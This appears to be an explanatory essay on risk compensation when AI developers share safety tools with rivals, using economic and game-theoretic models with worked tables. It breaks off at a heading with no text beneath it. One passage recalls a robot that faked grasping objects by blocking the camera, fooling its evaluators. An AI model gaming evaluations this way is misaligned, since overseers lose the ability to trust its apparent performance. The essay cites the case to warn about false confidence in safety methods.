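# Risk compensation when rival AI developers receive better safety tools

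## Why might giving a competitor safety tools make things more dangerous?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Economists sometimes call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Researchers have since looked for it in sport, public health and climate policy, and more recently in artificial intelligence. In AI, it bears on whether a company or state that has found a way to make AI systems less dangerous should share that method with a competitor.

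Opinion is divided on how a competitor would respond to better safety tools. Optimists expect it to build more safely because it now can, raising the level of protection that regulators, customers and other developers demand before anyone builds or releases a system. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that a laboratory that keeps its safety techniques private leaves other laboratories to push the frontier of capability without them. Pessimists expect the competitor to use the added protection to move faster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states that race to deploy risky technologies and concluded that where competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

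Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive web app about AI competition with the political scientist Robert Trager, presented the pessimistic view as a puzzle. Suppose safety researchers make a breakthrough that lets developers align many AI systems, though not all, with human values and with little loss of performance. The researchers explain it to every relevant company and government. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy several years later are just as risky as those deployed before the breakthrough.

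Risk compensation is a large part of the group's answer. A safety breakthrough would make a firm's system safer if the firm kept its performance the same. But the breakthrough would also let the firm build a more powerful system that is no more dangerous than the old one, and a firm that fears losing to its rivals has a reason to do so. According to the group, extra risk-taking usually reduces the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it. Competition could make the effect worse for AI.

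The puzzle describes one outcome of a model. The same model gives a better outcome when companies already build the most capable systems they can, because they can't go any faster. The result therefore depends heavily on restraint, which is the gap between what a developer builds or releases and what it would build or release if it had no fear of disaster. A developer with a lot of restraint can relax it when the danger falls.

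*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, notes that the United States may want China's AI to be safer because an accident there could do damage well beyond China. But it also raises the objection that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". Driving faster would largely mean using AI in new ways. Chinese organisations would be more likely to put a more controllable system into critical civilian and military roles, where a system that is only marginally safer, and still unreliable, might spark a crisis. American officials once had a similar fear about giving Pakistan nuclear launch controls.

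RAND also considers the objection that China's researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway, and answers that even a few months' lead could matter. That answer addresses the worry that capabilities might leak along with a safety method. It is weaker against the worry that developers with better safety tools will take more risks, as drivers with seatbelts might drive faster. If China will find the method by itself within months, withholding it delays the extra risk-taking and the protection by the same amount of time.

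### Who the rivals are, and what they might share

The rivals are companies and states, and both are already cooperating on safety to some degree. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI was working on safety with its top competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

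The United States and China are the state rivals that matter most. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that researchers from these two countries work together more than those from any other pair. Their governments have cooperated far less, though ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

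A safety tool here means any method, software or know-how that lowers the chance that an AI system of a given capability causes serious harm. The giver is the developer or state that shares the tool, and the recipient is the rival that gets it. One well-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that earn better ratings. Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are software for testing models. An international network of government safety institutes has used both in a joint trial. Testing software protects people only if the developer acts on the results. Know-how includes safety frameworks, which are documents that set out how a developer will assess dangers and which levels of risk it will not accept.

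### Ten releases a year

Some arithmetic shows how a good tool can fail to make anyone safer. Take a developer that releases ten systems a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and suppose that the chances are independent. The developer gets through the year without a disaster with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 81.7%. The chance of at least one disaster is the remaining 18.3%. (The figures are for illustration; nobody knows the real ones.)

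Now a rival gives this developer a tool that cuts the risk of each release from 2% to 1%. The yearly risk then depends on how often the developer releases.

| | Chance of disaster per release | Releases in the year | Chance of a disaster in the year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 2% | 10 | 18.3% | |
| After, same schedule | 1% | 10 | 9.6% | none |
| After, somewhat faster | 1% | 15 | 14.0% | partial |
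| After, twice as fast | 1% | 20 | 18.2% | full, very nearly |
| After, three times as fast | 1% | 30 | 26.0% | more than full |

Added risk-taking can cancel some of the safety gain (partial offset), all of it (full offset), or more than all of it (more than full offset), which leaves the danger higher than before the tool arrived. If the recipient keeps its release schedule unchanged, the tool cuts the yearly risk by 8.7 percentage points. Increasing to fifteen releases adds back 4.4 of those points, an offset of about half. Because the tool halves the danger of each release, the recipient has to roughly double its releases to cancel the gain, and the break-even point is 20.1 releases.

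The recipient can also offset the safety gain without releasing more systems. Suppose it still makes ten releases a year but builds more capable systems, each of which would carry a 4% chance of disaster without the tool. The tool cuts that to 2%, which brings the yearly risk back to 18.3%. An observer who counted only releases would see no change in the recipient's conduct. The yearly risk also leaves out severity, and a more capable system might do more damage when it fails.

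This behaviour is rational. At twenty releases, the recipient is as dangerous as before and has twice as many products to sell. But if the giver shared the tool to make its rival safer, it has gained almost nothing, and neither have the members of the public who would suffer in a disaster.

A safety tool can increase total expected harm even when the developer using it is careful and self-interested, if most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose, for illustration, that a release earns the developer 5 units and benefits nobody else, while a disaster would cause losses of 100 for the developer and 1,000 for everyone together, including the developer. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the developer expects to lose 20 to gain 5, so it doesn't release the system.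 If a safety tool cuts the chance to 2%, the developer's expected loss falls to 2, so it releases the system. Everyone together now expects to lose 20 to gain 5, so the public was better off when the system was too dangerous to release. Release is worthwhile for the developer at any chance below 5%, but for everyone together only below 0.5%, and the valley is the range between these figures. A stronger tool that cut the chance to 0.2% would make release worthwhile for everyone together.

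### Four effects that look the same from outside

Several other things can go wrong after someone shares a safety tool, and people often confuse them with risk compensation. They have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The term "moral hazard" comes from nineteenth-century insurance and was loosely defined from the start. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes a writer of 1885 who complained that it involved "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Economists later used it for changes in behaviour that insurance encourages and the insurer cannot detect, such as an owner declining to install expensive fire protection because the building is insured. The insurance shifts the loss to somebody else without making a fire less likely. The equivalent in the release example would be a government that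 promised to pay for any disaster. Each release would still carry its 2% chance of disaster, and a developer that responded by doubling its releases to twenty would raise the yearly risk to 33.2%.

Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, prefer the term "risk compensation" for cases such as condoms, where the protection lowers the danger itself and the same person chooses both to use it and to take more risk. A safety tool fits this description when the developer that adopts it also takes the extra risk. But they add that the situation moves back towards moral hazard when one party decides whether to provide the protection and others act on it. Giving a safety tool to a competitor has this structure. An AI disaster would also hurt many people besides the developer, so some harm is shifted to others from the start. In the dangerous valley, this shift is why the developer's choice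 differs from what is best for the public.

Crowding out happens when the recipient cuts its own safety work because somebody else has done some of it. The systems it builds need not be more ambitious than before. Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* reserve the term "risk compensation" for cases in which more safety work leads a laboratory to push capabilities further. The two effects can be hard to tell apart from the yearly risk alone. If the recipient stays at ten releases but cuts its own testing until the chance of disaster per release rises from 1% to 1.5%, the risk over the year is 14.0%, the same as for fifteen releases at 1%. Telling which had happened would require comparing the recipient's safety budget with its release schedule.

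Some methods that make AI systems safer also make them more capable, a side effect that Bucknall and colleagues call "capability externalities". RLHF is the usual example, because a model that does what people want is a more useful product as well as a less dangerous one. The size of this effect varies by type of tool. This capability spillover can raise the danger even if the competitor's attitude to risk never changes, because the competitor gets a more powerful system along with the protection.

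Trammell also suggests that RLHF may be a real case of risk compensation in AI. By making models more reliable, it may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, though he does not know whether the effect is large or small in AI. The case is hard to settle because RLHF makes models both safer and more useful. A laboratory that released stronger models after adopting it might have felt safer, or might simply have had better models to sell. The two effects can also reinforce each other. Guest and colleagues point out that a developer who sees less risk in a system will deploy it more widely, and that the extra revenue can pay for training a more capable one.

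False confidence means overestimating how well a safety tool works. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the people judging its performance believed it had succeeded. A safety method can similarly mislead a developer by making a system look well behaved without making it so. A method that does work on today's systems can also fail on later, more capable ones, after everyone has relaxed.

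In the release example, suppose the recipient believes that the tool has halved the danger per release to 1% when it has only reduced it to 1.8%. It doubles its schedule to twenty releases, expecting a yearly risk of 18.2%, about the same as before, but the actual risk is 30.5%. Risk compensation can also happen without this error. Guest and colleagues assume a developer with a reasonably accurate sense of the risk when they describe the dangerous valley. An outside audit that found the 1.8% could stop the mistaken recipient from doubling its releases, but a recipient whose tool really did cut the danger to 1% would pass the same audit and could still double them.

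## When would a single developer cancel out its own safety gain?

In the release example, the number of extra releases was an assumption. In *notes on risk compensation*, posted online in May 2024, the economist Philip Trammell instead derived the developer's response from what the developer wants. His model has one developer and no rivals, so any extra risk-taking comes from the developer's own wish for a better system. (Rivals tend to make the effect stronger.) Outsiders do all the safety work, so there is no developer safety work to crowd out, and the developer then decides how far to go.

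### The developer's choice

Call the amount of safety work S and the developer's choice C. Trammell's name for C is capability, but it covers both how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe at once, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe and people survive is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the ratio of capability to safety work matters. Survival is certain when C is zero, about 90% likely when C is a tenth of S, and 37% likely when the two are equal.

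The developer's utility is 0 if there is a catastrophe and C + k if people survive, where C is the AI's capability and k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. This linear form is less restrictive than it looks, because Trammell defines a unit of capability as whatever improvement adds one unit to the developer's utility. C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe, rather than no AI at all, as Trammell explained when a commenter objected that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe.

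The developer picks C to make its expected utility as large as possible:

(C + k) × exp(−C/S)

Adding a little capability raises the payoff from survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit. It also lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S per unit. The developer gains by going further as long as 1/(C + k) is larger than 1/S, and it stops when they are equal. That happens when C + k = S, which gives

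C = S − k

P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−1 + k/S)

If S is smaller than k, the formula gives a negative C, so the developer keeps C at zero, where survival is certain. The table shows what happens as outsiders do more safety work, for three values of k.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, k = 1 | Survival, k = 1 | Survival, k = 0 | Survival, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
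| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

With k = 1, a tenfold increase in safety work lowers the chance of survival from 100% to 41%. When S rises from 2 to 4, for example, survival would rise from 61% to 78% if the developer kept its capability at 1. But the developer triples its capability, which more than cancels the safety gain, and survival falls to 47%.

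The developer is better off by its own standards, since its expected utility is 1 when S is 1 and about 4.1 when S is 10. The economist David Henderson similarly argued in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* that people who drive faster because their cars are safer save time, a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out. But if outsiders wanted the safety work to make a catastrophe less likely, it has backfired.

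A developer with k = 0 considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe. It raises C in exact proportion to S, which cancels the whole safety gain, so the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work outsiders do. A developer with a negative k considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, so it gambles heavily even when safety tools are poor. Better tools do raise the chance of survival, from 14% to 33% in the table. The developer with k = −1 is the most dangerous of the three at every level of safety work, but also the only one that better tools make safer. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical.

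These results don't depend on this exact survival curve, but they do require extra safety work to stretch the curve sideways, so that the developer can multiply its capability by some factor and keep the same chance of survival. With P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, for instance, the developer sets C to the square root of S/3, and the chance of survival is two thirds whatever S is. Trammell gives P = S/(C + S) as another curve for which all his results hold, but the outcome there is worse than he says, because once S is above k, the developer's expected utility keeps growing with C. The developer then has no reason to stop at any level of C, and the chance of survival falls towards zero.

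### Why safety work acts like a price cut

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. A government that wants people to eat more carrots pays for better farming methods, so land that used to grow one carrot now grows 1.2. Carrots get cheaper, and the shopper will probably buy more of them. Whether she buys more or fewer potatoes depends on her tastes. If she likes a fixed ratio of the two in her stew, she spends some of her savings on potatoes. If she only cares about calories, she switches to carrots. A shopper whose utility is the number of carrots multiplied by the number of potatoes falls between these cases and buys exactly as many potatoes as before.

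The developer trades off capability (C) against its chance of survival, much as a shopper chooses between two goods. If it keeps survival at 90%, it can reach a capability of about 0.21 when safety work (S) is 2 and 0.42 when S is 4. Doubling S also doubles the capability it can reach at any other level of survival below 100%. Certain survival still requires C to be zero, whatever the value of S. An increase in S therefore works like a subsidy on capability, because the developer gives up less survival for the same capability.

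With k = 0, the developer's utility is capability multiplied by survival, so the developer behaves like the shopper who buys the same number of potatoes. A positive k gives survival some value even without capability. That makes capability and survival closer substitutes, so the developer moves further towards the one that has become easier to get.

The Peltzman effect takes its name from Peltzman (1975), who argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that safety rules had lowered the real cost of an accident and so prompted drivers to respond in ways that offset the gain. Econlib treats this as a case of the law of demand, by which people buy more of a thing when its price falls. But they spend more on it in total only if demand is elastic, meaning that the quantity they buy grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

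In Trammell's model, a unit of capability has a price of 1/S, and total spending on capability is C/S, which determines the chance of survival. When S goes from 2 to 4, the price halves. A developer with k = 1 triples its capability, so its spending rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the chance of survival falls. A developer with k = 0 doubles its capability and spends the same. A developer with k = −1 less than doubles its capability, from 3 to 5, so its spending falls from 1.5 to 1.25. A developer therefore more than cancels out its safety gain when its demand for capability is elastic, meaning that a lower price raises its total spending.

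In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman said that his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response but dispute its size in particular cases. Outside Trammell's model too, it is possible in theory for the response to more than cancel the safety gain. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, derived precise conditions for this in a model of accident losses, and also found that stronger risk aversion makes the offset larger relative to a policy's direct effect. That fits the table, where the developer with the most to lose from a catastrophe is the one whose survival chances drop as tools improve.

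### A limit on how far it is worth going

The analysis so far assumes that the developer can always gain more by building a more capable system, which Trammell considers unrealistic. Capability costs money, and at any given time there is a level beyond which more of it would not be worth the money even if it carried no danger. This level is called the performance ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is at C = 3, and k is still 1. The ceiling has no effect up to S = 4, as the developer raises its capability from 0 to 3 and survival falls from 100% to 47%. After that, capability stays at 3 while safety work keeps improving, so survival rises to 74% at S = 10 and 90% at S = 30.

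The chance of survival therefore falls and then rises as tools get better. In this example, S has to reach 6 before survival returns to 61%, its level at S = 2. Survival never returns to 100%. At S = 1 the developer built nothing dangerous, but better safety work led it to build a system that still carries some danger, even though that work has made the system much safer.

Trammell finds the sharp turn at the ceiling a little suspicious. It comes from measuring capability in units of utility. On a more ordinary measure, the benefits of extra capability would flatten out gradually near the top, and the developer would stop slightly short of the maximum. He expects that making planes 1% safer would make pilots slightly more careless, though not 1% more.

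Aircraft are Trammell's main example of the fall and the rise. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Making planes safe enough to fly in therefore increased the number of crashes. Once planes were widely used, further safety work greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight. Passengers would gain very little from reckless flying, perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video. The example is less exact than the model, because he counts all crashes when the danger goes up and crashes per flight when it comes down.

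Trammell's other case is a thought experiment about heroin. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, which he attributes to the danger. It is also illegal, but he thinks that is largely because it is so dangerous. People therefore get only a small fraction of the enjoyment they would get from a harmless version. Heroin now causes fewer deaths than alcohol. If it were made as safe as alcohol, Trammell thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol is today and eventually kill more people. He has no data on this, so the conclusion rests on his guess about how popular a safer heroin would be.

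The cases differ in how much fear restrains the activity. Airlines already fly about as fast and as often as anyone would want, so fear of crashing holds them back very little and safer planes mean fewer crashes, whereas fear prevents a great deal of heroin use. Trammell concludes that one should typically expect a more than full offset when two conditions hold: the developer would rather go without the system than suffer the catastrophe, and danger is keeping the developer far below its ceiling. He thinks risk compensation is probably only partial in most fields, because at least one of these conditions often fails, especially the second.

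A regulator could also impose a limit, and a limit on danger lets a developer turn a safety gain into speed in a way that a limit on capability does not. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a single leading AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Some of the rules he studied fix that division and the dates at which the laboratory reaches each level of capability, so the danger falls if safety research works well. Another rule caps the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time, given that it has not struck yet. Under that cap the laboratory slows down only as much as it must, so more productive safety research shortens the delay, and the monthly hazard stays at the cap until the laboratory can run at full speed below it.

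### A developer that misjudges the danger

In Trammell's model, the developer knows exactly how safety work affects survival, which real developers don't. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. In his scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would need at least 17 months to learn enough to keep its strongest model under the cap. If safety research were only 57% as productive as he assumes, the laboratory would need 30 months.

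In the model, a developer can more than cancel out the gain from better safety tools even when it judges the danger correctly, and an error about the danger can push the result either way. Suppose the developer with k = 1 always believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have, so it chooses C = 2S − 1. When S rises from 2 to 4, survival falls from 22% to 17%. With correct beliefs, it falls from 61% to 47%. The error makes the developer much more dangerous at both levels of S, but better tools lower the chance of survival in both cases.

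The results change more when the developer is wrong about how much *extra* safety work helps. If it thinks that doubling S lets it go four times as far at the same level of danger, the same step from S = 2 to S = 4 raises its capability from 3 to 15 and cuts survival from 22% to 2%. If it thinks that S has to quadruple before it can go twice as far, it underrates its tools and takes only part of the gain as capability, so survival rises from 78% at S = 4 to 83% at S = 16. This excessive caution protects people better than a correct estimate, which would bring survival down to 39% at S = 16.

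### The time before the developer responds

The developer in the model responds to new safety work at once. Trammell also considers the opposite case, in which the developer chooses its capability before outsiders do their safety work and can't change it afterwards. Then there is no risk compensation, and the full benefit of the work goes to survival. He thinks reality lies somewhere in between, because people adjust to what others have done, but only after a lag. If S rose from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would be 78% until the developer adjusted its capability and 47% afterwards.

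The benefit of a lag depends on its length. The model doesn't include time, but treating C/S as a yearly hazard gives a rough idea. The hazard is 0.5 a year before the new tool arrives, falls to 0.25 while the developer is still running its old system, and rises to 0.75 once it has built a new one. Compared with having no tool, each year of lag lowers the total hazard by 0.25, and each year after the lag raises it by 0.25. With a two-year lag, the total hazard since the tool arrived stays below what it would have been without the tool for the first four years.

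If tools keep arriving, the developer may never catch up. Suppose safety work doubles in the time the developer takes to respond, so that it is always responding to half the safety work that exists. Survival would then approach 61% as S grows, instead of 37%.

Risk compensation is also hard to observe because it happens with a lag. Trammell warns that someone who publishes a safety paper and sees no change in releases a month later has learned very little. He suggests that drivers might take a long time to respond to safer cars because they have to notice that fewer of their friends are getting hurt and then change their habits, and that governments may raise speed limits later still. An AI laboratory that tests its own systems could learn about a new tool's effects sooner, but it would still need time to build the next system.

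### Harm to other people

In the model, the developer holds back only because an existential catastrophe would kill it too. Other people may have more to lose. Suppose the public gains as much from capability as the developer does, but values life without AI at 5 while the developer values it at 1. With S at 1, the developer builds nothing dangerous and the public's expected utility is 5. It falls to 3.6 with S at 2, is 3.8 with S at 4, and doesn't return to 5 until S reaches about 8. The dangerous valley therefore also appears when the developer chooses how far to go.

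One commenter on the post doubted that the two sides differ like this. He thought safety researchers and people at AI laboratories want much the same things and mainly disagree about how large the danger is. He argued that even people who care mostly about the distant future should accept some risk from AI, because it could help with other threats to humanity. Trammell agreed that beliefs might matter more than preferences, but he would still expect people who care mainly about the next few decades to be more likely to work on capabilities, and those who care about the far future to be more likely to work on safety.

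Guest and colleagues add that the valley can also involve regulators or a public that puts pressure on a company, since they too might relax when a system becomes somewhat safer. A developer can also relax in this way when deciding whether to begin or continue training a system. Trammell's single developer can therefore represent everyone whose caution was keeping the system from being built.

For smaller disasters, the developer might escape most of the harm. *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) distinguishes rules that reduce what a person typically loses in an accident from rules that reduce the number of accidents. In its model people always respond by taking more risk, but harm to others rises under the first type and falls under the second. An AI tool that only helped a developer recover from its own failures would be like the first type. Most safety tools are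 meant to prevent disasters, but so is the safety work in Trammell's model, where survival still falls when k is positive and the developer is well below its ceiling. So we can't tell from the type of tool alone whether a developer would cancel out its safety gain, without knowing how much restraint there is.

### Is there any restraint to relax?

Another commenter argued that AI developers lack "meaningful restraint", and perhaps always will, and that the world may go "full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". In that case, developers are already taking as much risk as they can, so better safety tools can't lead them to take more, and safety work reduces risk as intended.

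He also thought that safety work could help even if developers did become cautious. When everyone is holding back, the main danger may be the one developer that sees less risk than the others and presses ahead. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. The work would therefore be useful where risk compensation is strongest. Trammell welcomed the point. In his model, safety work only lowers the danger at a given capability, so the model leaves out any effect the work has on what people believe.

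Trammell largely agreed that fear of disaster was doing little to restrain developers at the time, though he said he didn't know enough about AI to be confident. He thought there was a good chance that this would change. The systems of May 2024 were, in his words, "neither very capable nor very dangerous", so developers had little reason to hold back. If developers could one day build systems with enormous benefits but also large risks, a cautious developer would stop far short of the most capable system it could build. A better safety tool would then have much more effect on how far it went.

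By November 2026, there were fairly detailed proposals for developers to slow down. Gan modelled six possible rules for a leading laboratory, most of which would slow its gains in capability. He also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has argued for pacing, which means slowing those gains to give safety research more time, perhaps a year or two. These proposals are not evidence that any developer has slowed down. But if pacing worked, developers would be well below their ceiling because of the danger, and on Trammell's account that is when a better safety tool gives them the most reason to speed up.

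## What does competition add to the effect?

The developer in Trammell's model goes further because it wants a better system. A developer with rivals also worries that one of them will get there first, so it may accept risks that it would refuse if it were alone. Much of the later work on this follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety precautions, which runs from 0 to 1, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is also the probability that its AI is safe. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, µ is the highest capability a team can have, and e is enmity, which measures how bad it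 is for one team if another wins. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five teams run a 60% chance of disaster.

In this model, precautions always lower a team's score by the same amount, so it can't show how the teams would respond to a tool that made that loss smaller. Several later models can. This research is continuing. In 2026, Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can outrun a steadily rising level of safety, and Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much of AI laboratories' hurry comes from the prize for arriving first.

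### The frontier curve

Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe built the safety-performance model, which Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app. In the model, a firm with a given state of knowledge faces a tradeoff between making its system more capable and making it less dangerous. On a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a downward-sloping curve shows the highest performance the firm can reach at each level of safety, and the firm picks a point on that curve. Like a risky investment portfolio, a more dangerous system earns more as long as no disaster happens.

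A safety breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance. Firms with rivals have a reason to trade that added safety for more performance.

A small example shows how far they might slide. Two firms face the survival curve from Trammell's model, so a firm whose system has performance p avoids a disaster with probability exp(−p/S), where S is the amount of safety work. A disaster at either firm ruins both. If there is no disaster, each firm's chance of winning the market is its share of the total performance. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 1 the loser gets nothing, and the first firm's expected payoff is

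exp(−(p₁ + p₂)/S) × p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

Increasing performance raises the firm's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/p₁ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. These rates are equal when both firms set p to S/2. The chance that neither firm causes a disaster is then exp(−1), or 37%, for any value of S.

If S doubles, both firms double their performance and each still has a 50% chance of winning. Their expected payoffs stay the same because each firm's extra performance cancels the other's, whereas Trammell's developer ended up with a system it valued more after a safety gain. The firms' customers may get better products. A firm with no rival, certain of the same prize, would keep performance at zero and run no risk, so competition accounts for all of the danger in this example.

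Now add a performance ceiling at p = 3. Below the ceiling, each firm chooses p = eS/(4 − 2e).

| Safety work (S) | Performance of each firm, e = 1 | No disaster, e = 1 | Performance of each firm, e = 0.5 | No disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 0.33 | 72% |
| 6 | 3 | 37% | 1 | 72% |
| 12 | 3 | 61% | 2 | 72% |
| 18 | 3 | 72% | 3 | 72% |
| 30 | 3 | 82% | 3 | 82% |

Once both firms reach the performance ceiling, all the gain from better tools goes to safety. The more hostile pair reaches the ceiling at S = 6 and the milder pair at S = 18. Between those values, the hostile pair becomes steadily safer, while the milder pair uses every improvement to increase performance. The milder pair is still at least as safe throughout.

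Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes that only the largest safety improvements are sure to help when companies are still somewhat careful. The group adds that a breakthrough may also lead researchers to technologies that raise the ceiling. Some risk compensation would then return, though probably less than among companies far below the ceiling.

The group doubts that a breakthrough would leave the danger higher than before. In its model, that requires both a breakthrough that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the competition, a combination it thinks is highly unlikely in practice. The rule matters a great deal. Suppose the example used a different rule, under which a firm's chance of winning rises by ten percentage points for each unit of performance it leads by. With e = 1, both firms would stay at zero performance while S was below 5, because the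 extra chance of winning would not justify the danger. Above 5, both would jump to the ceiling. A tool that raised S from 4 to 6 would then cut the chance of avoiding disaster from 100% to 37%.

### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, the working paper on races between states, explains in more detail when this happens. In its model, two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, which goes to the first to deploy a new technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has some chance of moving up a level.

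Each state then decides whether to deploy the technology now and, if so, how capable a version to use, up to its own knowledge level. Using the most capable version it can build is a full-strength attempt. A state at level 2 can also make a partial attempt with a level 1 version, which is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it better.

An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both states, or have no effect. If both states make an attempt in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first, with ties broken by a coin toss. The other gets its turn only if the first attempt has no effect. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger, which gives both states a reason to wait.

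The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. The model does not cover rivals who would prefer a shared catastrophe to the other side's victory.

Competition makes waiting risky because the other state may win or cause a disaster in the meantime. The risk of a disaster can lead a state to gamble simply to end the race before its rival gambles. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also has a version in which a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, which removes this motive. The main results still hold there, because the fear of losing is enough to produce them.

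### How a better tool can raise the danger

The working paper looks for equilibria, in which neither state could do better by changing only its own plan. When there are several, it reports the one in which the race is least likely to end in disaster. Its main example starts with a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1. A partial attempt has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a state below level 3 has a 25% chance of moving up in each period. A level 1 version achieves nothing 50% of the time, compared with 5% for a level 2 version.

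*Safety Not Guaranteed* charts the result for two levels of enmity. Solving its equations at the same settings gives these figures.

| Danger of each full-strength attempt | What the states do at enmity 0.3 | Race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Race ends in disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Both wait, then make partial attempts if the laggard catches up | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | The same | 3.7% | 26.7% |
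| 18% | The leader makes partial attempts and the laggard waits, then both go to full strength if the laggard catches up | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 16% | Both always go to full strength | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 5% | The same | 5.3% | 5.3% |

At enmity 0.3, the safest pattern remains an equilibrium as long as each full-strength attempt carries a danger above about 20%. Below about 17%, both states go to full strength at every stage in the only equilibrium. A tool that cut the danger of an attempt from 25% to 16% would therefore raise the chance of a disaster from 3.7% to 17.1%, because the added risk-taking would far outweigh the tool's benefit.

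The change is easiest to follow when the laggard has caught up and both states are at level 2. If both make partial attempts, each faces an 8.7% chance of a disaster and a 45.6% chance of losing, for an expected payoff of about −0.22. A state that went to full strength instead would move first and very likely win. The expected payoff from doing so is about −0.26 if the danger is 25%, so the state holds back, but about −0.17 if the danger is 16%, so it goes ahead.

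The other state reasons in the same way. With both at full strength, neither is certain to move first, and each has an expected payoff of about −0.29. Both are now worse off than before the tool arrived, although each made the best choice available. By contrast, better tools never leave Trammell's developer worse off by its own standards.

A leader's earlier choices also depend on what it expects both states to do if the laggard catches up. If it expects both to make only partial attempts, being caught is not so bad, and it can wait for full mastery. If it expects a gamble at full strength, it has more reason to try to win first. That is why, at enmity 0.3, the leader waits when the danger of a full-strength attempt is 25% but makes partial attempts when it is 18%, even though a partial attempt is equally dangerous in both cases.

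Once the danger of a full-strength attempt falls below 17%, better tools reduce the total risk of disaster. Both states are already using the most capable version they can at every stage, so a safer tool can't lead them to do anything bolder, and each cut in the danger of an attempt brings an almost equal cut in the total. But even when that danger falls to 5%, making a full-strength attempt as safe as a partial one, the benefit doesn't make up for the lost restraint. The race then ends in disaster 5.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% when the danger was 25% and neither state made a full-strength attempt.

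Safety tools start to help at a higher level of danger when rivals are more hostile, because losing is worse for them. At enmity 0.6, both states go to full strength whenever the danger of an attempt is below about 30%, so the tool that cuts the danger from 25% to 16% lowers the chance of a disaster from 26.7% to 17.1%. Hostile states can still respond badly to a tool if the danger starts higher, such as when it falls from 35% to 25%. Hostility never makes a race safer in this model, but it makes safety tools more useful by removing caution that the tools might otherwise have removed.

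### How far to trust the result

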